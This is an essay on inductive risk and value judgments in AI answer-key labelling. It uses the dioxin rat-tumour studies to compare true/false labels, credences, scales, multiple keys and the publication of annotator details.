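Jeffrey compared reporting a credence to betting. Someone who offers odds of up to 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake will hold shows a credence of roughly 80%, but stepping onto the ice is all or nothing, and so is labeling a claim "true". The comparison also shows a weakness of credence labels on contested questions. A bet on the ice can be settled by seeing whether it holds, but no one can settle a bet about the effects of low doses of dioxin.

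### Is a probability also a verdict?

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 35% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 35%, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

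Whether labels can be free of value judgments depends largely on whether people can be unsure of their own credences. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, point out that an ideal reasoner would never be unsure of them, but that real people plausibly are. They also describe Daniel Steel's argument that scientists often lack precise credences and have to choose how to represent them.

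The dioxin claim shows how much room this leaves. Dioxin seems to promote the growth of cells that are already cancerous rather than damage DNA, and scientists disagreed about whether chemicals of this kind have a safe dose, below which they do nothing. Suppose our annotator gives the claim 5% if there is a safe dose and 80% if there isn't. She thinks the chance that there is no safe dose is between 20% and 60%. Her credence in the claim is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20% at the low end and 50% at the high end.

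Suppose a labeler must write down one probability. She finds every value from 20% to 50% equally plausible, and she thinks each point of understatement is three times as bad as a point of overstatement. Her best choice is 42.5%, three-quarters of the way up the range. A colleague with the same evidence who thinks overstatement is three times as bad would write 27.5%, and one who thinks both errors are equally bad would write 35%.

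Rudner is therefore right that value judgments can still affect the number, but their effect is much smaller. If the evidence best supports a probability of 35%, the table shows how much each label adds to the expected Brier score.

| Label | Added to the expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| "True" (100%) | 0.42 |
| "False" (0%) | 0.12 |
| 42.5% or 27.5% | 0.006 |
| 35% | 0 |

A developer could shrink the effect further by telling annotators to give the number they would expect to score best if the answer became known. Under the Brier score, that number is the average of the range, 35%, whatever the annotator thinks of dioxin or regulation.

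### Fitting a credence onto a scale

The form that annotators fill in can reintroduce value judgments. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalizing his assumption about how they report results. Advisers often have to use an agreed vocabulary, such as the IPCC's "likely" and "very likely", just as annotators often have to use a scale.

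If the developer's scale offers only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, an annotator with a credence of 35% cannot report it exactly. The nearest option is 25%, but someone who worries about missing a carcinogen may prefer 50%. Two people with the same credence could then give labels 25 points apart, a bigger gap than the 15 points between the annotators with opposite priorities. A scale with steps of five points would cut the gap to at most five points. This is probably the easiest improvement for a developer who already collects credences.

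### Values in the evidence

Even an annotator with a precise credence and a perfect scale relies on evidence that other people collected and classified. Douglas argues that these people face inductive risk too. They must decide what counts as a significant difference between two groups, how to describe an unclear observation and which background assumptions to adopt, and each choice could be wrong and harm somebody.

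Douglas's main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators later relied on when setting limits for dioxin. The toxicologists gave female rats dioxin for two years, then looked for liver tumours under a microscope. Other pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980, at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. She gives the number of rats with tumours in each reading.

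| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Part of the difference arose because the 1990 panel used a new system for classifying liver abnormalities. But its seven pathologists still disagreed about how to apply the system and settled the matter by majority vote. A pathologist who classifies every borderline slide as harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some tumours, and one who classifies them all as cancerous will do the reverse. Regulators then set looser or tighter limits, as Maine did when it relaxed its limit after the 1990 reading.

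Douglas argues that when a slide really is ambiguous, a pathologist who can foresee the consequences of each mistake should take them into account. She doesn't think this allows pathologists to see a tumour because they want to see one, since wanting a claim to be true is no evidence for it. She supports hiding from pathologists which rats received which dose, although hiding the dose couldn't fully work in this case because livers from the two higher doses also showed signs of poisoning.

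An annotator's credence in the claim about dioxin depends on these decisions, however careful she is. A simple way to estimate the effect of a low dose is to draw a straight line from the untreated rats to the rats on 10 nanograms. The share of rats with tumours rises by 35 percentage points between those groups in the 1980 reading but by only 16 in the 1990 reading, so the 1990 reading gives an estimated risk less than half as large at every low dose. Her credence of 35% therefore depends on the pathologists' thresholds, even if she has no acceptance threshold of her own.

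### Values in the models behind a probability

Parker and Winsberg argue that values can affect a probability even if nobody accepts or rejects anything along the way. Ideally, a scientist would calculate a probability from the new evidence and everything already known. This is impossible for a complex system such as a river or the atmosphere, so scientists replace part of their knowledge with a simplified computer model.

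People build such models for particular purposes. A national weather service wants accurate rainfall forecasts for its own country and cares less about Antarctica, so its scientists accept simplifications that mostly affect Antarctica. With other priorities, they would have built a different model and calculated different probabilities from the same knowledge. Past priorities can also keep affecting a model, because modellers often leave an inaccurate part in place when other parts compensate for its errors and replacing it could make the forecasts worse. For this reason, Parker and Winsberg think it is often infeasible to correct for the influence of these priorities on the probabilities. They also think this influence isn't especially prone to wishful thinking, since the priorities concern which quantities the model gets right and not which answer anyone hopes for.

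Something similar happened with the rats, although no computer model was involved. According to Douglas, a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s, and most studies had 50 to 100 animals in each group. If the lowest dose of dioxin gave liver cancer to one rat in a hundred, there would be a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that it caused none in a group of 50, so the experiment could hardly have detected the effect. Among 100 million people, a risk of that size would mean a million cancers. The budget is one reason the claim is still contested, although nobody set it to make low doses look safe.

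### Hedging until nothing is in doubt

Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid these value judgments by claiming less. They can report a range, say that a result is possible but not established, or say what follows if a disputed assumption is true, rather than choose one reading of the slides or one assumption about safe doses. He thinks elected bodies in a democracy, not a handful of experts, should then decide how much risk to accept.

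Douglas answered this in a later book, arguing that any statement about uncertainty could itself be wrong, and that a scientist who treats that possibility as unimportant is making a moral judgment. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic" or "coal burns". Such statements could in principle be wrong too, but nobody sensibly worries about that when making policy. He cites the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which lists six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

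Hedging works less well for labels, because a label has to be informative enough to train on. "It is possible that low doses of dioxin cause cancer" is beyond reasonable doubt, but so is "it is possible that they don't". A model that learned to answer every contested question this way would never be wrong, but it would not help a regulator who needs to know whether the probability is above 40%. A range of 20% to 50% is more informative, and it is enough for a parent who would act at 10%, but the regulator still cannot tell which side of 40% the probability is on. Annotators would also have to decide how wide to make each range, and they could avoid being wrong by choosing ranges too wide to be useful.

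Betz's conditional statements are more promising. The annotator can write "5% if there is a safe dose, 80% if there isn't" without deciding whether a safe dose exists. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging when the plain claim depends on standards of evaluation that are not widely shared, which gives a test for when to write such labels.

### What disappears and what remains

A label can depend more on whose credences a developer collects than on any single annotator's priorities. Douglas traces the belief in safe doses to toxicology, where an old maxim holds that the dose makes the poison, and the opposite belief to research on cancer caused by radiation, where a single particle can be enough. Suppose that toxicologists put the chance of no safe dose at 25% on average and radiation researchers put it at 55%. If both groups give the claim a 5% chance of being true if there is a safe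 dose and an 80% chance if there is none, the toxicologists' label is 24% and the radiation researchers' is 46%, even though nobody in either group has used an acceptance threshold.

| Source of influence | "True" or "false" | One credence | A credence for each assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad each mistake seems to the annotator | Can move the label from 0% to 100% | Can move it from 27.5% to 42.5% | Smaller still |
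| Which experts the developer asks | Remains | Remains (24% or 46%) | Smaller, as they don't take sides on safe doses |
| How pathologists classified the slides | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Which experiments people paid for | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Which claims the developer includes | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The last row doesn't affect the label for dioxin but, as with aspartame, it can affect the model's answer about an unlabeled chemical. If the key covered only chemicals that had caused public alarm, the model might judge a harmless chemical to be dangerous.

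### When the influence is harmless

Much of the influence in the table may do no damage. Scientists studied dioxin so closely because people were afraid of it, but the fear didn't cause the tumours in the rats. A government that spent ten times as much on the question, purely because of its values, would probably get a more accurate answer.

Some answer keys are still better than others. A label from someone who has read the study is better than one from someone who hasn't, and a credence of 35% is better than a verdict of "true" if the evidence supports about 35%. A developer can make both judgments without settling how strictly governments should regulate dioxin.

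Value judgments make no practical difference to the labels on many claims. All three readings of the slides found significantly more tumours in rats on the two higher doses than in untreated rats, so the claim that high doses of dioxin cause liver tumours in female rats doesn't depend on which pathologist one trusts. Douglas accepts that scientists needn't weigh the consequences of error when an error is very unlikely, or when it would affect nobody outside the field, as in research on the coherence of atom beams.

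Philosophers who want to keep values out of science have also moderated their position. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, argues for minimizing rather than excluding the influence of outside values when scientists accept or reject claims. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, distinguishes whether value judgments do affect the justification of claims, which many theorists believe, from whether they must, which is contested. The first question matters more to a developer, because an influence that is avoidable in principle still affects the model if nobody avoids it.

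An error of 7.5 points from an annotator's priorities is small compared with other errors. The model that Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence was off by an average of 21 points on unfamiliar questions, all of which had accepted answers. But priorities that annotators share can cause errors in the same direction on every claim of a certain kind. If most annotators worry more about missing a carcinogen than about a false alarm, they will overstate the risk of many chemicals. The regulator who acts at 40% would act on an estimate of 42.5% but not on one of 35%.

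### Credences as labels

A developer who wants to reduce these influences could start by collecting credences. This removes the effect of the acceptance threshold but introduces smaller effects from vague beliefs and coarse scales.

An annotator with an agenda can skew both probability labels and true/false labels. If one of ten annotators writes "95%" instead of an honest 35%, the average rises by six points, while ticking "true" instead of an honest "false" raises the share of "true" votes by ten points.

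Probability labels have drawbacks. Annotators take longer to produce them, and a guess of 35% looks as precise as an estimate that took a month. Users also have to turn the probability into a decision, which they wouldn't have to do with a plain "yes" or "no".

### Several keys

Averaging credences hides the dispute about safe doses. A developer could instead keep separate answer keys and train the model to say which one it is using. On dioxin, the model might answer that the risk is about 5% likely to be real if there is a safe dose and about 80% likely if there isn't, and add that US regulators have assumed there isn't. A user who gets this answer learns why the experts disagree, which a single estimate of 35% doesn't show. Douglas reports that countries assuming a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the United States.

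Attribution also lets anyone with the answer keys check whether the model has reported them correctly, even though nobody can check whether low doses of dioxin cause cancer. But users may mistake a correct report of a key for a correct answer about dioxin.

More keys also require more labels. Suppose annotators' credences in a claim have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 30 annotators in one key, the standard error of the average is 3.7 points. If the developer splits them evenly among three keys, the standard error rises to 6.3 points for each. Hiring 90 annotators would restore the original precision at three times the price.

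Someone also has to decide which views deserve a key. A key for an assumption that almost no specialist holds would give it the same standing as the others, and leaving it out would be a judgment about whose opinion counts. The regulator who sees 5% and 80% still has to weigh the two assumptions herself, probably with less knowledge than the annotators had, or choose the key that supports what she already wanted to do.

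### Publishing who labelled and how

Rudner proposed that scientists should become precise about which value judgments they are making, since no one can control judgments they don't notice they are making. For an answer key, this would mean publishing the instructions, the scale, each annotator's label and relevant background, and who paid for the work.

Such details can let a reader correct for a choice. Suppose, as a simplification, that of 50 liver slides, 9 clearly show tumours, 18 are borderline and 23 are clearly healthy. A pathologist who counts no borderline slides reports 9 tumours, and one who counts them all reports 27. If both publish their rules, a reader can see that the pathologists agree about every slide despite their different totals. Parker and Winsberg describe the same idea in terms of probability, with a scientist calculating how likely a chemical is to be carcinogenic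 given both the count and the rule that produced it.

Publishing annotators' names next to their labels on dioxin or vaccines would invite lobbying and harassment. Ackerman and colleagues kept the answers to their COVID-19 survey anonymous. Publishing only each annotator's profession and politics would be safer, but it might be enough to identify someone in a small group of specialists. It would also give people who dislike a label an easy reason to dismiss it. The paper industry paid for the 1990 reading of the slides, which is a reason to look at that reading closely but doesn't show that it was wrong.

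Someone who asks a chatbot about dioxin gets an answer of 35%, but most users will never open the document that describes the answer key. Researchers and journalists could use the individual labels to work out what the figure would have been with a different mix of annotators, but only the developer could retrain the model on the new figure.
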